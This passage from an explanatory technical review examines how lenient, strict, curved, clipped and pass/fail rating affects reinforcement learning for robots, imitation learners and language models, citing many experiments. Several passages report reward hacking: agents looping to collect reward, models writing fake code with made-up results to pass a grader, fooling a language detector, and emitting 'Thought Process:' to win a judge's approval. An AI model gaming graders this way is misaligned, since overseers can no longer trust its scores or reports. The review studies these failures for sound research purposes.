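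Success fell as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was significant even with these small groups (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. Many trainers seem to have adapted to their agent's discount factor. All trainers whose agents had a discount factor of 0 gave mostly praise, while most of those whose agents had 0.99 or 1 gave mostly punishment. One trainer, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key had any effect. Even so, 35 of the 42 learned reward models contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished.

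These experiments do not measure severity, because the moves had no reference scores. A trainer who gives mostly praise may be lenient or may have seen mostly good moves, although the Tetris results make the second explanation doubtful for some trainers. Knox and Stone also varied the discount factor rather than the offset, so their results show that human feedback is often high enough to reward delay, but not how much of the damage subtracting a constant would undo.

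A developer could try to remove positive circuits by making all rewards negative. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every way of ending the task is a success. If the agent can also end the task by failing, negative rewards may lead it to fail quickly.

Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested whether a robot's appearance makes its trainers more generous. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot picking up a soft toy and placing it in a target area, and pressed keys to praise or criticise it. Each person judged two good and two bad attempts by the robot with large, childlike eyes, and two of each with smaller eyes set higher on the face. The average ratio of praise to criticism was 2.65 for the cute face and 1.71 for the other. The study is weak evidence that cuteness causes leniency, because the difference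 was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.061, one-sided test) and people saw different random selections of recordings.

The researchers also tried a remedy in a simulated game. When a user often praised bad actions, the algorithm turned some of the praise into criticism at random. When two thirds of the feedback was positive, the agent earned more than with the original algorithm, but its total stayed below zero in all ten rounds. The algorithm identified undeserved praise using the game's true reward, which developers who depend on human feedback usually do not have. Reversing praise at random also adds noise, which subtracting an estimated offset would avoid.

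### Making the task continue

Knox and Stone tested a different remedy in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). They repeated the maze experiment with 107 new trainers, but the agent now treated the goal as leading back to the start, so reaching it no longer ended the reward. In the robot example, a robot that returns to the start after each success collects 1 + b on every step forever, while a robot that circles collects b. The offset adds 20b to both totals, so the goal stays ahead by the same amount.

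The agents now did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. The highest rate of full success came at 0.99, where most agents in the first experiment had struggled. Generous trainers were no longer at a disadvantage, and at discount factors up to 0.9, agents that received a larger share of praise tended to do better, as expected if praise follows good moves.

Using a low discount factor is a simpler way to avoid positive circuits, but the agent then learns only which move to make in each place. Knox and Stone tested what the successful agents had learned by blocking the usual route to the goal. Nine of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. In a separate test that started from ten squares off the usual route, 18 of those 19 agents reached the goal every time. Agents with a high discount factor can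 therefore learn something about the goal itself, which is a reason to correct the offset or change the task instead of lowering the discount factor.

Knox and Stone then added a pit closer to the start than the goal, so that an agent could end an attempt by failing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agents again did much better when the task continued after each ending (p < 0.0001 for reaching the goal at least ten times). When the task did not continue, a weaker planning algorithm beat the nearly optimal one. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker algorithm was less able to find the positive circuits, so pursuing the wrong objective hurt its performance less.

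### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Researchers found the same problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of ratings. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. Developers commonly set the agent's reward to either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. Both rise with D, so they rank steps in the same order.

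*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows how a positive reward creates survival bias, a tendency to keep the task going. Suppose every expert step earns R and every other step earns 0. An agent can copy the expert until just before the goal, then alternate between a wrong step and a right one. This loop earns more than finishing when the discount factor γ is above about 0.618, whatever the size of R. Negative rewards create termination bias, a tendency to end the task as soon as possible by any available route.

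They tested both rewards on five small navigation tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only success ends the task. In the other three, failure also ends it, for example when the agent opens the wrong door or touches lava. For comparison, they trained agents with D fixed at 0.5, which made the reward the same on every step, so it contained no information about the expert. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts from three training runs with 20 attempts each.

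| Reward for each step | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant, +0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned, always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant, −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned, positive or negative | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The constant rewards are the clearest test of a pure offset. With a constant reward of -0.69 per step, the agent solved Empty every time without any information about the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. The same penalty never produced a success in RedBlueDoors, where the agent had to open a red door before a blue one but opening the blue door ended the task in either order. The learned positive reward contained information about the expert, but its level made that information almost useless.

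The last row shows the reward that Jena and colleagues recommend, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for steps that look like the expert's and negative for others. It had the best results, but each task had only three training runs, so its smaller leads over the negative reward may be due to chance. They prove that looping is not worthwhile if right steps are rewarded with exactly R and wrong steps with exactly −R. But by the same calculation, at a discount factor of 0.99, adding only about 1.5% of R to every step would make the loop worthwhile again.

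Jena and colleagues also tested an earlier remedy that learns a separate reward for the state after the task has ended. It succeeded in 83% of attempts on DoorKey but only 26% on GoToDoor. They attribute this to the method's inability to tell a good ending from a bad one.

These biases can make an algorithm look better or worse than it is. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks in which an agent could either continue to a time limit or stop early. Each step was worth +1 in the first task, so continuing was best, and −1 in the second, so stopping early was best. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second. A third implementation succeeded on the second and failed on the first. A researcher who used only one of these tasks would mistake the bias for skill at imitation.

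### Initial value estimates and exploration

An offset can affect learning even in a task that never ends. Many algorithms keep an estimate Q of the total future reward from each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. When the agent tries an action, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

R + γ × (best estimate in the next state)

where R is the reward for the step. The estimates usually start near zero, so the first update moves Q towards R. If a lenient rater makes every R positive, any action the agent has tried looks better than those it hasn't, and the agent tends to repeat it. If a strict rater makes every R negative, the untried actions look better and the agent explores them.

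Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, show that adding b to every reward has the same effect as lowering the initial value estimates by b / (1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.99, a half-point offset is equivalent to shifting those estimates by 50 points. Enough experience would correct the estimates, but an agent that keeps repeating its first choices may never get it.

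In the maze experiments, Knox and Stone gave some trainers an agent that updated its estimates mainly for squares near its current position. Praise raised the value of nearby squares, while distant ones kept their initial value of zero. Even when the task continued after each success, this agent took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for an agent that updated all squares equally.

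Sun and colleagues used the effect deliberately. In offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record and cannot test new actions, a positive shift improved the performance of two existing algorithms and a negative shift made it worse. Caution is useful in this setting because the agent cannot discover that it has overestimated an untried action. When the agent could explore, a shift of −0.5 improved a standard deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate Q, on a set of five tasks. They also tested a method that gives the agent a positive bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. With this network, the bonus made exploration worse until they subtracted a constant to make it negative.

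They state that a constant shift leaves the best policy unchanged, but their derivation sums the shift over infinitely many steps. Müller and Kudenko point out that this overlooks tasks that end. The exploration test included such tasks, among them driving the car up the hill and finding a goal in a maze, where a negative reward on every step also gives the agent a direct reason to finish sooner. The improvement there could come from better exploration, this added incentive, or both.

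The same doubt applies to a later replication. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a deep Q-network to choose how many candidates a genetic algorithm tests at each step of its search for a hidden string of bits. The network's reward was the improvement in the best candidate minus the number of candidates tested. The researchers then added a constant to every reward and compared the best policies they found. The table gives the average number of tests needed per bit, so lower is better.

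| Constant added to each reward | 100 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.44 | 8.62 |
| +1 | 6.81 | 8.60 |
| +5 | 6.79 | 8.55 |
| −1 | 5.68 | 7.04 |
| −3 | 5.42 | 6.48 |
| −5 | 5.52 | 6.12 |
| Near-optimal policy, for comparison | 5.31 | 5.75 |

The negative shifts clearly helped, while the positive ones made results worse or changed them little. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploration. The policy changed more between evaluations with a shift of −3, and making the network choose more actions at random had not solved the problem.

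A run ends when the algorithm finds the string, so subtracting 3 from each reward also adds a penalty of three tests per step. This counteracts the unshifted network's tendency to settle on the smallest group, which uses the fewest tests in a single step but requires more steps. Another result suggests that exploration does not fully explain the improvement. Without discounting or a shift, the figure for 100 bits fell from 6.44 to 5.50, almost as low as with the best shift. The original network may have failed partly because it gave too little weight to the tests a long run requires. Changing the initial estimates directly while leaving the rewards alone would separate the two explanations.

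### Training on answers from an older policy

Language models usually receive a single score for a complete answer, so the number of steps doesn't matter. But developers often generate a large batch of answers and keep training on it while the policy changes. This is called off-policy training, because the answers no longer come from the current policy.

The proof that an offset cancels relied on the probabilities of the current policy π. If the answers come from an older policy μ and the algorithm makes no correction, the offset contributes

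b × Σ μ(y) × ∇log π(y)

This term is generally not zero. It is b times the direction that makes the older policy's answers more probable, so leniency moves the current policy back towards the older policy and severity moves it away.

This example reuses answers A and B, with reference scores of 8 and 6 and a fixed baseline of 7. In it, the older policy produced the two answers equally often, and the current policy already picks A 80% of the time. The table shows the average update to the log-odds of A and the result of continuing to train on the same stored answers in small steps.

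| Rater | Scores minus 7 | Average update | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1, −1 | 0.5 | Always A |
| Strict (subtracts 2) | −1, −3 | 1.1 | Always A, but always B from a start below 25% A |
| Lenient (adds 2) | 3, 1 | −0.1 | A 75% of the time |

The lenient rater's scores make the policy worse, because both stored answers count as good examples to copy. The strict rater's scores make the policy improve faster from this starting point, but both answers count as bad examples, so a policy that rarely picked A would learn to avoid it altogether. If the developer subtracts each rater's own average, all three raters' scores produce the result in the first row. Weighting each stored answer by π(y) / μ(y) would also cancel the offset on average, although these weights can add a lot of noise when the two policies differ greatly.

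Arnal and colleagues (2025) proposed deliberately lowering the baseline in a method called asymmetric REINFORCE, or AsymRE. According to *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), the method subtracts a constant from the usual baseline, the average reward, so that the policy learns more from good answers than from bad ones. Arnal and colleagues supported the idea by analyzing a simple problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options. Subtracting the constant is equivalent to adding a term to ordinary REINFORCE that rewards imitating the older policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets this term as useful caution because it keeps the policy near scored answers. The current policy may also learn little from an older policy's failures, since it might no longer make the same mistakes.

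*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives a formula for scores of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the policy passes a share p of the time and the developer raises the baseline by δ, each pass gets a weight of 1 − p − δ and each fail a weight of −(p + δ). With p = 0.5, lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes the weights from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.6 and −0.4. (The paper presents Arnal and colleagues' method as raising the baseline, but *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which compares its own method with AsymRE, also describes a reduction, and only a reduction gives passes more weight.)

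If the baseline stays fixed, a rater who is 0.1 too lenient has the same effect as a developer who deliberately lowers the baseline by 0.1. The level of the scores also matters when there is a penalty for leaving the starting policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* shows that, with this penalty and off-policy data, the best policy is a stable end point only if the baseline reaches a particular value at that policy. In the notation of the previous section, that value is β × log Z, which rises by b when a rater adds b to every score. A fixed baseline would then be wrong by b, while a baseline set to the same rater's average score for a group of answers would also rise by b.

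A constant offset does not change what the usual methods for training language models learn, even from old answers, provided that the methods subtract a group average and one rater scored the whole group. The offset can change what is learned if a developer uses a fixed baseline, or compares stored scores from one version of an LLM judge with a baseline from another.

### Step-by-step scores for language models

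Developers can also score each step of a language model's reasoning, or each action of an agent that searches the web or edits files. If they add up the scores, the same arithmetic applies as in the robot example. The experiments with human trainers and imitation learning measured the effects of a constant offset in small navigation and control tasks, so conclusions about language models are inferences from those results.

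Suppose one solution has four useful steps with reference scores of 0.9 each. Another contains the same four steps plus four steps of padding with scores of 0 each. Both add up to 3.6. If the rater adds 0.1 to every step, the short solution gets 4.0 and the long one 4.4. If the rater subtracts 0.1, they get 3.2 and 2.8. The padded solution therefore wins under the lenient rater and loses under the strict one, although both raters score each padding step 0.9 below a useful step.

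Subtracting the group average does not help here, because the two solutions received different total offsets. The lenient rater's scores become −0.2 for the short solution and +0.2 for the long one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would turn this small difference into −1 and 1. With the reference scores, the two solutions tie, so the policy would not change.

Averaging the step scores instead of adding them makes the offset cancel. The short solution averages 0.9 and the long one 0.45, and a lenient rater raises both by 0.1. Using the lowest step score also works. But both rules change what the policy learns. With an average, the policy can gain by leaving out a necessary step that would earn a mediocre score. With a minimum, it gains nothing from improving any step except the worst.

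A language model agent that decides when to stop faces a choice closer to the robot's. A lenient rater of individual actions could teach it to keep making harmless searches, and a strict one could teach it to declare the job finished too early. Length limits and a penalty for departing from the starting policy would restrain both habits, so the agent's error may be less extreme than that of a robot that circles forever, but it should be in the same direction.

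A similar problem can arise even when the rater scores only the final result, if some runs never produce one. Suppose the developer gives unfinished runs a default score of 0 on a scale from −5 to 5. A correct but clumsy result with a reference score of 1 should beat an unfinished run, but a rater with a severity of 2 would give it −1, and the policy would score higher by running out of time. To avoid this, the developer has to shift the default score by the same amount as the rater's scores, or have the rater score unfinished runs too.

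A developer can check for these effects without knowing the rater's severity by adding a small constant to every score, retraining, and comparing how long runs last and how often the agent gives up.

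## Curved, clipped and pass/fail scores

If a rater takes two points off every answer, subtracting a baseline removes the effect, but real raters are seldom so regular. On several of the essay sets in Sunkavalli's audit, for example, the LLM judges were more lenient with weak essays than with strong ones. Scores also can't go past the ends of the scale, and many training methods record only whether an answer passed. In these cases leniency changes the gaps between scores as well as their level, so subtracting a baseline no longer removes it.

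### Harsh and generous raters in machine translation

Nguyen and colleagues tested curved scales in 2017. They first trained two translation systems, German to English and Chinese to English, on human translations of TED talks. Each system then made one pass through about 165,000 sentences, learning from one simulated rating of each translation. The rating was the translation's BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 1, distorted by the power curve described earlier. They tried seven values of the power ρ, from 0.25 (generous) to 4 (harsh).

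With undistorted scores, this training raised the average sentence score by 2.82 BLEU points for German and 1.08 for Chinese. For most values of ρ, the systems kept at least 90% of that gain. Only the harshest raters (ρ = 4) reduced it substantially, by up to 35%, with the largest loss for Chinese. Generous raters reduced the gain for German by at most 7% and did not affect the gain for Chinese.

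At ρ = 4, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. Nguyen and colleagues report only that it falls to "less than 0.08", which is true but makes the effect look up to ten times smaller. They conclude that such low scores leave little signal to learn from. That may not be the whole explanation, because their optimiser, Adam, adapts its steps to the usual size of the updates and so largely compensates when all differences shrink equally. But the curve reduces a small difference between two translations to about a tenth of its size near 0.3 and almost triples it near 0.9, so a few very good translations dominate the training. The baseline may also have contributed. It came from a second network that predicted the ratings. The researchers had first trained this network on undistorted scores, so it initially predicted far higher scores than a harsh rater would give.

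Random variation was more harmful than moderate harshness. When the simulated ratings varied as much as those of real people, the gain fell by about 30%. Every rating in a run followed the same curve, so the experiment does not show what happens when harsh and generous raters score different translations.

### Curved rewards for language models

No one seems to have run a comparable test of harsh and generous raters on a modern language model, but researchers have deliberately curved the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the reward of a reference answer and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. An answer that equals the reference gets 0.50, and answers that score 2, 4 and 6 points higher get 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. The policy gains a lot by beating the reference but almost nothing by raising an already high reward,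 which limits how much it can gain by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The subtraction also cancels any constant offset in the rewards. This curve is known and applies equally to every answer, unlike a human rater's.

*GOPO* (2026) trains on the ranks of the rewards and ignores the size of the gaps between them, so a curve that keeps the answers in the same order has no effect. In a test with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 125. With GPT-5 as the judge, the model from that step won 53% of comparisons against the final GRPO model. In a summarisation test with a smaller model, the corresponding figure was 50%. Training on ranks therefore produced similar quality sooner, but not clearly better quality. The drawback is that scores of 8, 6 and 4 have the same effect as scores of 8, 7.9 and 4.

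### How a curve can reverse two policies

A curve that preserves the ranking of individual answers can still change which of two policies ranks higher, because training compares their average scores. Suppose policy P always produces answers worth 0.5, while policy Q produces answers worth 0.9 or 0.2 equally often.

| Rater | Average for P | Average for Q | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.55 | Q |
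| Generous (takes the square root) | 0.707 | 0.698 | P |
| Harsh (squares the score) | 0.25 | 0.425 | Q |

The generous rater still ranks 0.9 above 0.5 and 0.5 above 0.2. But taking the square root adds about 0.25 to Q's poor answers and only 0.05 to its good ones. Q's average therefore rises by 0.15 while P's rises by 0.21, which puts P ahead. An offset could not cause this reversal because it would raise both averages equally. The two policies tie at a power of about 0.6, well within the range that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

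If the policy could reliably produce an answer worth 0.9, all three raters would train it to do so. The curve matters when the outcome of an attempt is uncertain. The policy might try an ambitious proof that fails half the time, or write a safe partial solution. A generous rater of this kind favours the safer approach, and a harsh one favours the riskier approach. Subtracting the group's average does not help, because the scores of the two approaches still differ by the wrong amount. The curve can also reverse the ranking of two finished models when a developer compares their average scores.

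### Clipping and tied scores

Clipping is the extreme case of a curved scale, because the scale becomes completely flat at its end. The table shows the effect of a lenient rater adding five or six points to answers A, B and C before GRPO standardises the recorded scores within the group.

| Rater | Recorded scores for A, B, C | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8, 6, 4 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
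| Adds 5, stops at 10 | 10, 10, 9 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 |
| Adds 6, stops at 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |

(These figures divide by the population standard deviation. The values of 1, 0 and −1 given earlier for the same answers use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger.)

With the reference scores, training neither promotes nor discourages the middle answer, B. With five extra points, it promotes B as strongly as A. Standardising can't restore the lost difference between A and B, and it enlarges the remaining difference between B and C. The recorded gap between B and C shrinks from two points to one, but the standardised gap grows from 1.22 to 2.12. With six extra points, all the answers tie and the policy learns nothing from the group.

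*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a related result for a reward that combines an LLM judge's score for a plan with whether the plan works when executed. If the judge gives every plan for a problem the same score, the score doesn't affect how the plans rank, and training depends on execution alone. This is also approximately true if the judge gives nearly every plan a high score.

A lenient rater produces more ties as training improves the answers. A strict rater gives many weak answers the lowest score, so most of their ties occur early in training and on hard prompts.

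Coarse scales also cause ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had LLM judges check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. For each criterion, the judge gave either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. They trained two small models on the resulting rewards, with eight answers per question, and had a stronger LLM grade the trained models.

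Ratings produced fewer tied pairs in all eight settings and fewer completely tied groups in seven. The models trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B, the more capable judge, and three of the eight with a weaker judge. The largest gain with GPT-OSS-20B was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a scientific test. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

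With GPT-OSS-20B, the ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than the verdicts did in all four settings, so any benefit must have come from something other than accuracy, probably the extra distinctions between answers. The ratings were also more stable than the verdicts in seven of eight settings when Zhang and colleagues told the judge to be conservative, neutral or permissive.

### Pass marks and thumbs-up ratings

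An otherwise harmless offset produces a different set of rewards once a pass mark is applied. The table shows this for the running example, with a pass mark of 5.

| Rater | Passes | Rewards for A, B, C | Standardised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A | 1, 0, 0 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 |
| Reference | A, B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 |
| Lenient | A, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

All three raters' original scores would have led to the same update. After the pass mark is applied, the strict rater's scores make B less probable, the reference rater's make it more probable, and the lenient rater's have no effect. Subtracting the average reward afterwards does not remove the offset, so the developer has to correct the scores before applying the mark or move the mark by the same amount as the offset.

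Strictness can be useful here. Pass/fail scores provide the most contrast when about half the answers pass. If each answer has a 50% chance of passing, all eight answers in a group get the same score less than 1% of the time. At 90%, this happens about 43% of the time, and the same is true at 10%. A developer may therefore want to raise the pass mark as the policy improves, even if the original mark correctly defined an acceptable answer.

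With a thumbs-up button, each user sets their own pass mark. If only the strict user sees B and only the lenient user sees C, B gets a thumbs-down and C gets a thumbs-up, although B is better. When users are assigned to answers at random, differences in strictness can help. If equal numbers of strict, reference and lenient users rate every answer, A gets a thumbs-up from all of them, B from two thirds and C from one third. The averages recover the order of the answers and the equal gaps between them, which no single user's ratings could do.

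Nguyen and colleagues tested coarse ratings in their translation experiment. Rounding the scores to six or more levels did not reduce the gain. Rounding them to 0 or 1 made the gain smaller, but both systems still improved by at least one BLEU point. The pass mark was then 0.5, above the average sentence score of both systems, so the simulated user was fairly strict. The researchers did not try other pass marks, so they did not measure how much the mark's position mattered.

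### Filtering training examples

Developers also use pass marks to select examples for further training. In the running example, the selected answers have an average reference score of 8 with the strict rater, 7 with the reference rater and 6 with the lenient rater. A stricter rater selects better examples but fewer of them, so the best level of strictness depends on how many answers the developer can generate.

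The filter can also change the mix of topics. Suppose the strict rater judges medical answers, the lenient rater judges legal answers, and A, B and C are typical of both fields. Three quarters of the selected examples will then be legal, even though the two fields started with equally many answers of equal quality.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, two of which bear on filtering. In one, researchers trained models on majority-vote labels and used a checker to adjust the votes. Only 25 to 39% of what the checker approved was correct. Weighting the votes by this weak checker's verdicts still beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but discarding the votes it rejected made results worse.

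The other study examined cheating that a filter had let through. Researchers trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which obtained their reward by cheating. Two of the models started cheating within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Selecting the examples by true success rather than by recorded reward removed this inherited behaviour.

### False passes and false fails

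Many developers now train language models on pass/fail rewards from automatic graders, especially for mathematics and programming, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A grader may compare a final answer with an answer key, run a program against tests, or use an LLM to judge the answer. It can reward a wrong answer (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false fail). Lowering a rater's pass mark produces more false passes, and raising it produces more false fails.

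Rule-based graders for mathematics tend to be too strict, because they may not treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. LLM graders are more often too lenient. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 500 maths problems, a rule-based grader had 10.4% false fails and no false passes, while an LLM grader had 16.2% false fails and 33.6% false passes. There are exceptions, such as a reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct answers and passed only 2.0% of wrong ones.

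Random mistakes have a simple effect on the average reward. If a share f of wrong answers pass and a share m of correct answers fail, wrong answers earn f on average and correct ones earn 1 − m. The difference is

J = (1 − m) − f = 1 − f − m

On average, random mistakes add an offset of f and multiply the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers by J. Subtracting the group's average removes the offset. As long as J is positive, the average update still favours correct answers.

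Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compared the two kinds of mistake at the same J. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight answers, and randomly flipped some of the correct verdicts. They ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| False passes | False fails | J | Solved after training |
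|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

At J = 0.3, the over-strict grader did 1.4 points better than the over-lenient one. Rad and colleagues conclude that false passes are often more damaging, and Gupta and Joshi repeat this as a general finding. But the theory in *Rate or Fate?* suggests the result depends on how often the policy is already right.

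In that theory, the speed of learning under GRPO is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. At a true success rate of 12.8%, the strict grader passes 3.8% of answers and the lenient one 73.8%, which gives standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.44. The policy should therefore learn about 2.3 times as fast from the strict grader at the start. With groups of eight answers, the predicted advantage falls to about 25%, because almost three quarters of the strict grader's groups contain no pass. Both figures treat all problems as equally hard. Once the policy is right more than half the time, the advantage switches to the lenient grader.

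The experiment stayed within the range that favours strictness. Rad and colleagues cite their theory of late training in support of their result, but the theory favours leniency, since it predicts that the last errors disappear faster when there are no false fails.

### A tolerance that is too generous

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied both random grading mistakes and mistakes that follow a rule. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. The models began at about 20% correct, and a perfect grader was available for comparison. Some of the faulty graders accepted any answer close enough to the right one, which amounts to setting the pass mark too low. The table gives the percentage of new problems that the models solved on one attempt.

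| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes answers within 100% of the right number | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

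Random false passes harm Qwen slightly more than random false fails do, but random false fails are considerably more harmful for OLMo. Random leniency is therefore not always worse than random strictness.

The generous tolerance did much more harm than random leniency. By about step 50, nearly every answer passed, so more exact answers earned little extra reward. The same failure occurs in the clipping example, where a lenient rater gives everything a 10. A pass mark that is too low does the most harm to a policy that can already reach it. Egashira and colleagues found that performance fell during training at every tolerance they tried except 0.01% when they started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions and often came close to the right answer.

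Accepting wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, halved the range of wrong answers that passed but led to worse results than accepting both, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided tolerance teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

The graders that rejected a particular format usually did little harm, because the models could learn another format. In an extreme test, a grader failed every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector. These graders still passed correct answers in some form, whereas a grader that failed every answer in a subject would leave the policy nothing to learn from in that subject.

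The word "python" was disastrous because the models began to write fake code with made-up results, which still passed. LLM judges can have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A grader's average leniency on a fixed set of answers would not reveal this risk, because the policy may produce the phrase that the grader wrongly approves only after training has rewarded it.

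Not every false pass has this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examined programming tests that accidentally accept some wrong programs. They found that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The models were small (up to 1.5 billion parameters) and did not learn to seek out the gaps in the tests. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might.

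In the programming experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped the test results of a whole group of answers together. With 20% of groups flipped, Qwen3-8B finished within one percentage point of the model trained on correct results, though the uncertainty allowed a loss of almost three. They also tried unequal rates of false passes and false fails, but that test could not show which was worse. All the answers in a group tie whether every failure becomes a pass or every pass becomes a failure, so swapping the two rates leaves the training signal unchanged. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as advice to avoid false passes first, but Plesner and colleagues say it establishes no such preference.

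### Graders that reject correct answers

Over-strict grading is common in real training data. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 maths answers that a popular rule-based grader had rejected. Two LLMs agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The main causes of the wrong rejections were differences in wording, formatting and notation.

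Early in training, the grader marked every answer wrong for 50% of the problems. According to LLM labels, the policy had actually failed every attempt on only 35%. It had solved the other 15% at least once, but learned nothing from them because every answer in the group scored zero. These were often hard problems, where a rare success is especially valuable.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues trained a small LLM to recheck only the rejected answers. This raised the average score on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the improvement came from a test the researchers had built from hard-to-verify answers, where scores rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. They had also chosen training problems on which the original grader failed correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

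*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found that rule-based graders were stricter with stronger models, which solved more complicated problems and gave correct answers in forms the rules did not cover. On one difficult dataset, these graders rejected up to 22% of a strong model's correct answers. Adding a general-purpose LLM to recheck rejections raised the trained model's average on six maths tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. More computing time did not close the gap for the model trained with rules alone.

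Huang and colleagues then tried a rechecking model trained specifically for the job. It recognised more correct answers on a fixed dataset, but the policy learned to exploit it, and the best version of the policy averaged only 55.6%. Making a grader less strict therefore helped only as long as the policy could not produce wrong answers that the grader would pass.

Another remedy corrects for the grader's estimated error rate without changing the grader, much as an analyst subtracts a rater's severity. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a small LLM to recheck some of the rejected answers and estimate the share of false fails, then adjusts the policy update. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. With artificial errors tied to format, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2,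 but with real graders the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The adjustment has to come after group standardisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

An accurate but expensive grader can also help even when the developer uses it only part of the time. Egashira and colleagues replaced the over-tolerant grader with the perfect one on every tenth step, and this removed most of the damage. For the grader that rewarded the word "python", they needed the perfect grader on every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the models mostly kept producing the rewarded word, but they learned to combine it with correct answers.

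## Choosing a model on one evaluator's scores

A developer with several finished models can have an evaluator score each model's answers and then choose the model with the highest average. An evaluator who is equally strict with every model lowers all the averages by the same amount, so the choice doesn't change. Leniency matters if different evaluators score different models, if the developer compares the averages with a fixed standard, or if an evaluator is more lenient towards some models than others.

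### The parts of a score

The score that rater r gives to an answer from model m has four parts:

score = q_m + b_r + c_rm + noise

Here q_m is the model's average quality on the reference scale and b_r is the rater's offset. The term c_rm is the rater-by-model interaction, which is positive if the rater is especially lenient towards this model. The noise includes the rater's inconsistency and the variation between answers.

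In a crossed design, every rater scores the outputs of every model. If rater r scores models K and L, the expected difference between their averages is

(q_K + b_r + c_rK) − (q_L + b_r + c_rL) = (q_K − q_L) + (c_rK − c_rL)

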